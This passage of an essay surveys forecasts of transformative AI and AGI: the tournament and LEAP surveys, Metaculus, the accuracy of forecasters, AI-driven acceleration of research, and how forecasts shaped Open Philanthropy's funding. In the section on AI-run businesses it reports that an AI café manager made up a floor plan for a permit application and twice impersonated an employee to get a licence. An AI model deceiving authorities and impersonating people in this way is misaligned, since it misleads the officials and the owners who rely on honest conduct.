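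The teams' write-ups show how some of these errors arose. One team reported that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data for the price of computation. Many had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article that the question mentioned, and had predicted future prices higher than those already available. To forecast spending, many people multiplied the current cost by a modest factor.

The superforecasters didn't accept Cotra's model. With their inputs, it gave a 35% chance of affordable TAI by 2070, about nine times the probability they gave to TAI itself. Some of the difference may arise because the model estimates only when the computation becomes affordable, while the superforecasters were forecasting actual economic growth.

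### The LEAP panel

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. It asked about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The two surveys since then have covered catastrophic risks and possible benefits, so the panel's latest AGI dates appear to be from the April–May survey.

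The definition requires a commercially available system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

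People who quote 2050 usually leave out the condition. Multiplying through by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median is in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because the median answers to two questions needn't combine so neatly.)

Even 2050 is later than the 2042 that AI Impacts' respondents gave for HLMI at the end of 2024. This is odd because HLMI is harder to achieve, since it includes physical work and must cost less than human workers. The panel includes many economists and policy researchers, and its question requires a product on the market, which may explain part of the gap.

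Another question in the same survey comes closer to TAI. Panelists gave probabilities for the level AI's impact would reach by 2040 on a ten-point scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised for technologies. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Experts gave an average of 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, for a combined 35% chance of a change roughly as large as the one Karnofsky had in mind. The combined figure for superforecasters was about 32%.

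This is well above the 20% or so that the experts gave to AGI by 2039. Part of the difference may come from comparing averages with medians, since a few high answers raise an average. Panelists may also think that AI could transform the world without outperforming nearly every professional at nearly everything. The 35% is a better guide to the panel's view of TAI than the year 2050.

### Metaculus and its two AGI questions

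Anyone can forecast on Metaculus by entering a probability distribution for the date of an event, and can change it at any time. Metaculus keeps each person's most recent forecast, ranks these from oldest to newest, and gives the forecast in position *n* a weight proportional to e^√n. It then shows the median of the weighted average of the distributions. On a question with 1,900 forecasters, the newest 60 or so forecasts carry half the weight, and the newest 200 carry about nine-tenths. The community date therefore responds quickly to news, but it mostly reflects the views of far fewer people than the total number of forecasters.

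Two of its questions account for most of the Metaculus dates that people quote.

The "weakly general AI" question requires a single system that can pass a fairly easy Turing test, answer reading questions that depend on common sense, do well on the math section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam), and explore every room in *Montezuma's Revenge* after at most 100 hours of play. The "first general AI" question requires a pass on a harder, two-hour Turing test, high scores on academic and programming benchmarks, and a robot that can assemble a complicated model car.

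The date for the harder question has moved a long way:

| When | Community median for the first general AI |
|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2070 |
| October 2022 | 2040 |
| 2025 | About 2030 |
| Early 2026 | 2033 |
| July 2026 | October 2032 |

The 2022 date comes from Hadshar. The 2025 date comes from Sarma and colleagues, who describe a fall from 50 years away to five. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) gives the early 2026 date, along with a 25% chance by 2029. The last date comes from Metaculus's list of questions on 26 July. The forecast date was about three years later in early 2026 than in 2025, though some of that difference could be rounding, because "five years" is approximate.

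### When the question drifts from the event

The community median for weakly general AI was 2028 in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, and August 2028 in July 2026. AI advanced a great deal in between, so the question's wording probably explains much of why the median barely moved. The question requires that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams, which would be hard to prove for a company that trains on much of the web. Someone also has to run a single system through all four tests, including an old video game, and companies have little reason to do that. The date may now depend more on when someone runs the tests than on when AI becomes generally capable.

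Questions need precise criteria so that people can agree on who was right, but the person writing the criteria has to guess which tests will still matter years later. The harder question also requires a robot, so even if AI took over most office work, the question would stay open until a machine could handle small car parts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* complains that platforms are always catching people out over resolution criteria.

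LEAP lets its panelists decide whether AGI exists instead of using a checklist, so its question is partly about their future opinions. If they raise their standards as AI improves, the date moves later even if the technology advances as expected.

The institute ran into a related problem with an earlier question, which asked what share of panelists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" progress as the best description of AI at the end of 2030. It first reported the answers as the probabilities of those scenarios, then corrected the wording after critics objected. A forecaster who is sure 23% of her colleagues will choose "rapid" might give rapid progress almost no chance herself. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s …* (2025) also objects that even the "slow" scenario described something close to AGI, so people who expected less progress had no suitable answer.

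### What is a good record worth here?

Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions about politics and economics that resolved within about a year. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. This result is impressive, but it is little evidence that they can predict events as far away as 2047.

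Forecasting groups with strong records can also disagree sharply. In October 2022 the tournament's superforecasters gave about a 5% chance that advanced AI would exist by 2035. Three months later, Samotsvety, a team that has done very well in forecasting competitions, gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030. Both groups' definitions centred on a difficult Turing test. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, but its release is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

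No question about TAI has resolved, so the only direct evidence comes from nearer questions. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities that participants had given to what actually happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
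|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Language models improving faster than expected would produce all four surprises, so together they count as one test, which favours the specialists by perhaps 3 to 1. Treating them as four separate tests would multiply the ratios to about 65 to 1. The 3 to 1 ratio is a reason to trust the specialists more about AI over a few years, but it is far from decisive.

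Across all the resolved questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, the experts by more. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Superforecasters seem to expect less change generally, which made their forecasts more accurate on climate technology but less accurate on AI.

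Individual participants in both groups did worse than a simple rule that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but there was no sign that it beat the rule. The institute points out that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit simple rules. Still, the result modestly supports forecasters who extrapolate measured trends, at least over two or three years.

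LEAP's early record is similar. At the end of 2025, the median expert expected the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very hard programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. However, the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five, each worth almost seven percentage points.

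When the spring survey opened, the longest 80% time horizon METR had measured was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Less than three weeks later, on 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added a model with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. Experts also thought an 80% horizon of eight hours was as likely as not by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028. If horizons keep doubling every four months, as they have recently, going from three hours to eight would take less than six months.

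In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the panel, compared many such forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it had reached $100 billion by July. Todd attributes many of his own errors to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the faster one, and the faster one continued. If other forecasters did the same, the many misses came largely from one reasonable hedge.

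Some forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in another survey were about right on two benchmarks, fairly close on two more, and 20 points too low on a fifth, the cybersecurity test Cybench. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. This matters because TAI depends on AI's effects as well as its abilities, and people who have underestimated what AI can do may still judge well how quickly it changes the economy.

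A forecaster could reasonably move LEAP's dates earlier because of these misses, but the record doesn't show by how much. In the tournament, accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with views on long-range risks, so picking out the best short-range forecasters wouldn't identify one position to adopt. The same limit applies to AI forecasters, since the AI that won the Metaculus Cup in September 2026 did so on questions that resolved within months.

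### Forecasters who read one another

Surveys, platforms and compute-based models are less independent than they look. Sarma and colleagues treat them as independent methods, and argue that the signal is stronger because all of them have moved towards earlier dates. But some tournament teams cited Cotra's report in their forecasts of spending and hardware prices, and Hadshar then used those forecasts in Cotra's model. Other teams cited Metaculus, if only to say that it was too optimistic about AI. Metaculus users can also see the community forecast before they enter their own.

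A standard formula shows how much this matters. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two people's errors is *ρ*, their average is only as good as the average of this many independent forecasters:

**n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]**

If the errors of 1,900 forecasters have a correlation of 0.3, averaging their forecasts is about as accurate as averaging those of three independent forecasters, or about ten if the correlation is 0.1. Nobody has measured the correlation for AGI dates, but it is unlikely to be near zero because forecasters read the same reports and watch the same product launches.

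Discussion can also bring forecasters closer together without making them better informed. During the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the spread among the few AI specialists grew by 35%. The superforecasters may have learned from each other's arguments or just moved towards the middle, which reciprocal scoring gave them a reason to do. The agreement was also mostly within groups. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that the organisers had hoped experts and superforecasters would converge, but on most risks they didn't.

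Forecasts that don't copy one another can still depend on the same evidence. If a survey, a platform and a model all give earlier dates because METR published a surprising measurement, each revision may be sensible, but together they provide no more evidence than the measurement did.

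## Why do informed people still differ by decades?

Forecasters who read one another's work and watch the same measurements still give dates decades apart. The table lists five prominent forecasters' dates and what each was forecasting. Amodei's and LeCun's dates are as Sarma and colleagues report them.

| Forecaster | Event | Date | Month or year of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | AI at the level of a Nobel laureate in several fields | 2027 to early 2028 | January 2026 |
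| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | A superhuman AI researcher | More likely than not in 2027 | November 2026 |
| Toby Ord, philosopher | AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that doubles the pace of science and technology | Median 2038 | First half of 2026 |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of Epoch AI | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 | 2025 |
| Yann LeCun, Turing Award winner | Human-level AI | "Several years if not a decade", perhaps much longer | 2024 |

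The dates differ partly because forecasters define the event differently. The event Kokotajlo forecasts could happen inside a single company long before AI can do every remote job, which is the event Erdil forecasts, so both could in principle be right.

LeCun, the best-known sceptic, isn't really at the late end. A decade from 2024 is 2034, four years before Ord's median. He disagrees mainly about the route. He argues that language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the world, have no sensory contact with it, and can't plan. He wants to build systems that learn by observing the world, and the French site Alliancy reported in September 2026 that he still rejected language models as a path.

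The forecasts also overlap more than their central dates suggest. Ord's 80% interval runs from three to 100 years. Earlier in 2026, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. That interval includes Erdil's date.

Amodei's forecast is the easiest to check. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in autumn 2025, counts the forecast as wrong if, by the start of July 2027, AI clearly can't automate essentially all AI research, most scientific research that people can do remotely, and the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. Redwood gave the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true. Amodei's January 2026 version allows up to a year longer.

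Modest differences on several questions can produce a gap of decades. Suppose TAI by the early 2030s requires five things: AI that speeds up AI research, skills that carry over from tests to real work, enough chips and money, quick adoption, and no deliberate slowdown. Someone who gives each a 90% chance gets 59% overall, while someone who gives each 70% gets 17%. The first person's median date falls by the early 2030s, and the second person's could be almost any time after that. This calculation treats the five as independent, which they aren't, and as all necessary, which depends on how TAI is defined.

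### Research that feeds on itself

In September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The figure is hard to interpret, because Anthropic's own models did the rating and people still supervised the work. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company had said in August that its models had not reached a line in its safety policy, the point at which AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI helps build a better successor.)

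METR's assessment in November, which led Kokotajlo and his colleagues to revise their dates, is better evidence. Its staff spent eleven weeks on company data, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that they also interviewed roughly 15 employees. By Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) gives the 95% interval as 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses, with great uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of it. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which matches the 1.7-fold speed-up that the AI Futures Project attributed to AI.

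The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and Lorica points out that it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. By the same arithmetic, AI's own contribution would be only about 1.3. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check. METR warns that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look better than it is.

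In July there was still a good alternative explanation, which the podcaster Rob Wiblin gave in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. Anthropic's index had jumped with Mythos Preview, gaining about six months' worth of progress in three months. It then rose at its old rate for two months, even though Anthropic's researchers were using Mythos in their work. Wiblin thought the jump came from the model's size, rumoured to be five times that of its predecessors. He said another acceleration would be a big deal. Between July and October, Anthropic finished training three more models, all still unreleased when METR reported. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are still consistent with a single step at Mythos, but that the internal models rule this out.

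Anthropic's position on its own threshold also changed quickly. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares two documents from November. On the 9th, the company said it didn't think its newest released model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. On the 10th, it told investors that it had met the threshold, judging by the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress. The two statements are compatible, but the second is partly a forecast, so it isn't independent evidence for other forecasts. METR took a stronger view of the existing models. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that those of mid-July had already met the threshold.

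Even a real doubling wouldn't show that the process feeds on itself. If AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times faster and leaves the rest alone, then:

**overall speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − s) + s ÷ k]**

Anthropic's employees told METR that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers this very weak evidence, but if it were true of 45% of the work that determines the pace of progress, overall progress would be 1.7 times as fast. Even if AI did that 45% instantly, progress would be only 1.8 times as fast. Progress can keep accelerating only if AI also takes over much of the remaining 55%, which might include choosing research directions and waiting for experiments to finish on scarce chips.

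Wiblin gives several reasons to expect the remainder to be hard to overcome. Anthropic's research staff has grown from tens to thousands without radically changing the pace of progress, and the company's documents seem to imply that its research depends more on computation than on staff numbers. Problems also get harder as a field advances. One AI researcher told him that work which once took a year of a PhD would now take an afternoon, partly because of shared code, but that this had only kept the field moving at about the same speed.

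METR, however, saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, computation or data over the next twelve months. It isn't confident about this because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's redactions by arguing that publishing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

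The pace in 2027 should narrow the dispute. If AI is taking over the rest of the research process, the speed-up should climb well past twofold without a matching increase in chips, and similar reviews of OpenAI and Google should find something like it. Kokotajlo should move his dates later if the speed-up stays near twofold all year, while Erdil will find it hard to keep his own dates if it reaches fourfold.

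### From tests to shops and cafés

On METR's tasks, AI has progressed faster than sceptics of Anthropic's forecast expected. In autumn 2025, Redwood Research extrapolated a 50% time horizon of 16 hours for the end of 2026, and METR had measured at least that by spring. On real work, however, AI appears to be well behind Anthropic's forecast. In Redwood's sketch of the progress needed for the forecast to come true, by September 2026 AI would usually complete engineering tasks that take people many months. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 35% of real research tasks that take people four to eight hours.

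Wiblin collected results from tests that get steadily closer to running a business:

- *GDPval*, an OpenAI test, covers well-defined computer tasks from 44 professions. In September 2025 the best models beat human professionals about 40% of the time. By July 2026 graders preferred the human answer to that of Claude Fable 5 less than 5% of the time, although the later graders were themselves AI systems.
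- In *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine. The best models finished with about $1,000 in 2025 and $10,000 a year later. The test's creators think a good human player would make over $60,000.
- *AA-Briefcase* sets a month's work in fields such as product management, with thousands of untidy files. The best model got everything right on about 3% of the tasks.

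The company Andon Labs has gone further and put AI models in charge of real businesses. An AI called Mona runs a café in Stockholm. It hired two baristas and found suppliers of electricity and broadband, but it also invented a floor plan for a permit application, bought 120 eggs that the café can't cook, and twice impersonated an employee to get an alcohol licence. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The balance of a San Francisco shop, also run by AI, fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months.

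The losses are weaker evidence than they look, because most new cafés fail under human owners too, and nobody ran a second café with an inexperienced human manager for comparison. The kinds of mistake are more informative. Wiblin thinks the AI running the San Francisco shop handles daily operations fairly well but almost entirely neglects long-term strategy. Developers find that sort of skill hardest to train because no computer can score it quickly.

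The dispute is therefore about how much training on checkable tasks improves performance on tasks that are harder to check. If it helps a lot, more of the same training could be enough for AGI, but if it helps only a little, AI could become a superhuman programmer and remain a mediocre manager. Wiblin says that nobody outside the companies knows how much it helps, or even whether the gap between AI's performance on tidy and messy work is shrinking.

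People who expect early dates reply that AI research is closer to programming than to running a café, so AI might automate it first and use the extra progress to fix its other weaknesses. They also say that sceptics have been wrong about what was missing. In October 2025, many people in the industry thought that useful agents would need a way to keep learning on the job, or some other major change in design. Two months later, programmers were handing whole projects to Claude Opus 4.5, and Wiblin could find no progress on any of the supposed obstacles. This counts against the claim that useful agents need a new design. It doesn't refute LeCun's claim, which is about human-level intelligence, but it is now harder to say which failure he would expect to see next.

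If AI ran a business at a profit in competition with human managers, Wiblin would change his view substantially, and LeCun should too. If the models of 2028 have mastered every programming test but still can't keep a café stocked with milk, people who expect transformative AI early should conclude that skill at programming carries over little to other work.

### Chips, money and the cost of thinking

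The computing power available for AI has been tripling every year. That can't continue for long, because the number of machines that print advanced chips is growing by only about 20% a year. Better chips make up some of the difference, and the AI industry covers the rest by taking chips and memory that would otherwise go into phones, games consoles and ordinary computers. Wiblin expects this source of growth to run down by about 2030.

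A rough calculation shows why growth in AI's computing power would slow. Suppose AI uses a fifth of the world's advanced chip production and each generation of chips improves by 40% a year. If that share stayed fixed, more machines and better chips would increase AI's computing power about 1.7x a year. For it to triple each year, AI's share of production would have to grow by nearly 80% a year, and AI would be using all advanced chip production in under three years. After that, a tenfold increase in computing power would take more than four years instead of two. The starting share is invented, but halving it would postpone the slowdown by only about fourteen months.

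This helps explain why so many forecasts are either early or late, depending on whether the forecaster thinks the present boom can reach TAI.

Money could run out sooner than chips. Wiblin puts the industry's investment in 2026 at around $600 billion and estimates that it needs a similar amount in yearly revenue to earn a good return. In July he thought OpenAI and Anthropic were on track for a combined annual revenue rate of more than $200 billion by the end of the year. Anthropic's gross margin on running its models had risen from 38% to over 70% in a year, so it isn't selling them at a loss. The price of renting an H100, a chip from 2022, had gone up by half since December 2025, when it would normally have fallen. But investors are nervous. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, from 3 December 2026, describes a disappointing stock-market debut for Anthropic and an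 expected junk rating for its debt, and says that OpenAI's listing has probably slipped to 2027.

Another worry is the cost of using models rather than training them. Developers have improved results partly by running models for longer on each question, and they pay for that extra time whenever someone asks one. Ord, who has written a series of essays on the cost of scaling, expects appreciable slowing from 2027. In January 2026 Wiblin argued that longer running times might account for more than half of the gains of 2025, and that AI was on its way to costing more than the people it would replace.

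He has since largely withdrawn the argument. Redwood Research analysed METR's tasks and found that AI's cost had stayed at around 3% of what a human would charge, even as the tasks got longer. Models think for hundreds or thousands of times longer than they did a few years ago, but mostly because people give them bigger jobs, which would take a human longer too. At 3%, a company could let a model think for about 30 times longer before it cost as much as a person. This rebuts the claim that AI is already becoming uneconomic, at least for the kind of task METR uses, but it doesn't show that thinking for longer will keep producing better answers.

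The growth of training compute between 2028 and 2030 will be the best guide here. If compute is still tripling each year in 2029, the shortage was less serious than Wiblin expects. If its growth slows but models keep improving at the same rate, compute mattered less than nearly everyone in this debate assumes.

### The slow spread of technology

Some forecasters accept that very capable AI may come soon and still expect the economy to change slowly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. As Sarma and colleagues summarise it, several obstacles delay AI's economic effects after the technology works. Factories and robots take time to build, and regulators have to approve new uses. Firms have to reorganise before they benefit, so productivity can stagnate or fall at first, a pattern economists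 call the *productivity J-curve*. Workers and voters may also resist. On this view, economic transformation could come in the 2040s or later even if the technology arrives much sooner.

The main evidence on the other side is how quickly people have started paying for AI. Anthropic's revenue reached an annual rate of $47 billion in May 2026, after growing for five and a half months at a pace that would multiply it by 85 in a year. That pace won't last. Wiblin notes that if it did, the company's revenue would equal the whole world's output in early 2028. But customers outside the AI industry don't spend tens of billions of dollars on something they can't use.

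This evidence shows fast adoption, which is still far from transformation. The $200 billion a year that the two leading companies were heading for is less than 0.2% of world output. To meet the definitions of TAI based on growth of 20–30% a year, AI would have to add well over $20 trillion of output in a single year. Revenue understates the benefit, since customers presumably gain more than they pay, but not by a factor of a hundred. Programmers are also an unusually easy market, because they like new tools and don't need permission to use them.

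Amodei has supported both sides of this argument. In a 2024 essay he wrote that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", since experiments, construction and institutions all take time. In a video for investors released on 10 November 2026, he predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's and heart disease would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’* notes that drug developers are much less optimistic. Even his forecast allows eight or nine years between Nobel-level AI and its full effect on medicine. He seems to disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor more about how long the obstacles last than about whether they exist.

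If AI really does the typical tasks of the 44 professions in GDPval better than experienced people, and at a small fraction of the cost, output per worker in those professions should rise sharply within a few years. If it hasn't by 2030, either the obstacles are as large as Narayanan and Kapoor believe or GDPval exaggerated what AI can do. Interviews with the firms involved could probably show which explanation is right.

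### Deliberate slowdowns

The usual assumption that nobody will deliberately slow AI development became less reliable in 2026. More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement calling for an international effort to develop ways to manage its speed. In September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, disagreed. OpenAI said in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and in September announced a further pause for its most capable models.

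So far, the companies have done much less than they have called for. Amodei published his appeal on 12 September, in the middle of METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic, when the company was improving its models at nearly twice the old pace. In a second essay, he set out five elements that he thinks any effective AI law should contain. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that by trying to lead the race responsibly, Anthropic pushes its competitors to race as well. Exame's *A IA pode ficar mais inteligente que os humanos* (2026) reports that Sam Altman has told OpenAI's staff that the company is open to slowing the development of its leading models, and that Amodei has suggested slowing or suspending the adoption of AI in some cases to give workers time to adjust. Slowing adoption would delay the economic effects of AI but not the growth of its capabilities.

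How much a slowdown delays TAI depends on how many companies take part and for how long. A two-week pause at one company delays its own progress by at most two weeks, and the first arrival of TAI by less, since competitors carry on. A return to the earlier pace by all the leading companies would matter more. Suppose they keep improving their models 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, and at that rate will reach a milestone in thirteen months, in early January 2028. If they all returned to the old pace tomorrow, the same progress would take about 25 months, until around January 2029. A year is a long time for people preparing for TAI, but it is small compared with the gap between Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts.

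A slowdown could change late forecasts more than early ones because it has more time to happen. If there is a 5% chance each year that governments impose a serious halt, the chance of one is about 10% before the end of 2028 and over 60% before the end of 2045, so someone with a median in the 2040s has to forecast politics almost as much as technology.

Forecasters would have reason to move their dates later if several companies accepted a binding limit on training compute or on AI's role in research, and outside inspectors confirmed their compliance. Statements of support should have little effect on their forecasts. A second METR review of Anthropic, a year after the first, would show whether the company had adopted the slower pace it asked for.

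## How have these dates been used in decisions?

Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority four years before Cotra estimated a median date for transformative AI. It considered a modest probability that transformative AI would come fairly soon enough to justify that decision, and much of the later argument is about whether it was.

### A one in ten chance by 2036

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky argued that AI risk did well on Open Philanthropy's three criteria because the problem was very important, few others were working on it, and money could probably help. He called it a larger "bet" than the foundation was making on any other cause that year, though not necessarily in funding. Part of the case was what Open Philanthropy described as a "nontrivial probability" of TAI within 20 years. In a later note, Open Philanthropy gave the figure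 as at least 10% by 2036 and conceded that many people would dispute that so large a change could happen within a few decades.

Cotra's report was partly a test of that figure. In a 2021 interview with Filan, who hosts a podcast about research on AI risk, she said the foundation mainly needed to know whether there was a convincing case that TAI was fairly plausible, with a probability in the "tens of percent", within 10 to 20 years. If there was, the foundation would give more to AI relative to other threats to humanity's future, and more to such threats relative to other causes. It could also make more specific grants, because staff could guess which companies would build TAI and what kind of system they would train. And it would have a better argument for persuading other people to work on the problem.

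She expected that the foundation's plans would have changed much more if she had found no plausible route to TAI within 30 years. It would have talked less about AI and put more into slow projects, such as working with high school students or spreading the principles of careful reasoning over a generation. Talking to the machine-learning researchers of 2021 would have been of little use, since their successors would have been the people who mattered.

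By Cotra's account, Open Philanthropy had already been betting on the case in which TAI arrives within 10 to 20 years, so her report supported the existing policy. Her forecast gave TAI a 15% chance by 2036, above Karnofsky's 10% threshold. Her median mattered little, because a forecast with the same early probabilities and a median of 2070 would also have been above the threshold. Davidson's estimate, based on the number of years in which researchers had tried and failed to build such AI, was just below it at 8%.

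### Did the foundation rely on 2050?

In December 2025, Yudkowsky claimed in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that bad forecasts had done damage by controlling Open Philanthropy's funding, and that the foundation had promoted them at the expense of better ones. He meant Cotra's median estimate, which was 30 years away, and a report by her colleague Joe Carlsmith that put the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5%. He recalled staff telling him that these reports represented the foundation's view, and that his own organisation, MIRI, should expect funding decisions to be based on roughly that view.

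Yudkowsky didn't accept "at least 10% by 2036" as a defence. He argued that a small probability from a respected source can reassure people who ought to be alarmed. He imagined a ship that has hit an iceberg, where a few passengers are beginning to listen to a man shouting about lifeboats. Someone in an expensive suit then announces that, by his analysis, there is a 10% chance of the ship sinking as early as next week. Yudkowsky asked for evidence that, before ChatGPT came out, people with earlier dates or higher estimates of the risk had controlled substantial amounts of money, or that the foundation had put its reputation behind their views. He said that tolerating dissent didn't count.

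Several replies were about what people had believed. The philosopher William MacAskill recalled that people around the foundation generally expected TAI sooner than Cotra's report did. Toby Ord had asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for their forecasts in 2017, and their eight median dates ranged from 2024 to 2079, with a median of 2034. These forecasts are a good answer to Yudkowsky's claim that Oxford shared the error, but those researchers weren't making the foundation's grants. Karnofsky, who helped run the foundation, gave TAI a 50% chance by 2060, later than Cotra's median. This fits Yudkowsky's recollection that when the foundation's leaders disagreed with Cotra, they usually expected later dates.

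One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* thought that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding had gone to projects aimed at earlier dates and higher risk than the two reports implied. Many of the staff thought they had a better chance of making a difference if TAI came early, so they concentrated on that case whatever the median forecast was. According to another reply, the published forecasts had therefore made little difference to grants for technical research.

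If these recollections are accurate, they answer the criticism only as it applies to which projects the foundation chose. A later date could also have affected how much it spent. A funder could choose every AI grant with TAI before 2036 in mind and still set its total budget as if the chance of that were 10%. A funder who put the chance at 50% would presumably have spent more, or spent sooner.

A list of grants wouldn't settle this either. The foundation gave money to OpenAI in 2017, and one commenter pointed out that it could have done so because it expected AI soon, because it didn't, or for reasons unrelated to timing. Better evidence would be internal documents showing what budget the staff would have recommended if the median estimate had been 2035.

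Some of the later limits on spending may have another explanation. In the podcast episode *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure says that the foundation's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that staff could then fund only projects that were obviously safe for it. The podcast's hosts admit that the episode is one-sided. A forum user, Cirstea, had complained that the foundation didn't seem to have updated its spending plans even after people moved their dates earlier. If Habryka is right, forecasts may have had little to do with those plans.

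Yudkowsky's complaint about publicity is stronger. Cotra's draft said it did not represent the foundation's institutional view, and she asked people not to share it widely. But Karnofsky explained it to a general audience, and in Cold Takes' *Where AI Forecasting Stands Today* he disclosed that many of the technical reports he relied on came from the organisation he helped lead. Davidson's model of AI takeoff, which gave much earlier dates, took longer to reach the public. An engineer who worked on it says that the basic model existed by December 2021 and that a nearly final report was ready well before ChatGPT's release. The foundation published the report two months after that release, following a year of checks and revisions. So for most of 2022, staff had an estimate with earlier dates, while outsiders knew mainly about 2052.

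Publishing Cotra's model also helped people who disagreed with its date. Kokotajlo recalls that the model gave a median of about 2030 when he used his own inputs. Yudkowsky replied that if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, people start with an intuition and look for inputs to match it. Kokotajlo says that working with the model changed his intuition.

It is also too early to say that 2052 was wrong if TAI means explosive economic growth, as in Cotra's definition. Matthew Barnett told Yudkowsky that his own median for TAI in that sense was still around 2045.

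### The year in a title

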